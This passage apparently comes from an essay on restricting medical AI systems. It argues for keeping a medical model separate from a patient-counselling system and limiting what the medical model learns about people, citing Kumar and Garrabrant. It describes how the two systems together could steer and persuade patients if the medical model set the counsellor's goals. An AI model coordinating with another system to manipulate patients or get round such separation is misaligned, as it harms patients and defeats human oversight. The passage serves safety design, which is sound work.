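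Separating the two jobs protects patients only if the systems stay separate in practice. If the medical model could set the counselling system's goals, the pair could steer patients as effectively as a single unrestricted model. The medical model would also learn about people if it received reports of which recommendations patients accepted and how the counselling system persuaded them. It would be safer to send the medical model only symptoms, test results and the number of doses taken, and to have a person set the counselling system's goals.

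On present evidence, the restriction makes most sense for systems that design drugs or analyse test results and never talk to patients. Those systems would lose little from it, and Kumar and Garrabrant's argument fully applies to them. The case is much weaker for a model that regularly talks to patients, because it needs some understanding of people to do its job safely, and filtering may not remove its ability to persuade. Money spent on restricting such a model would probably be better spent on measuring how much it influences patients' decisions.
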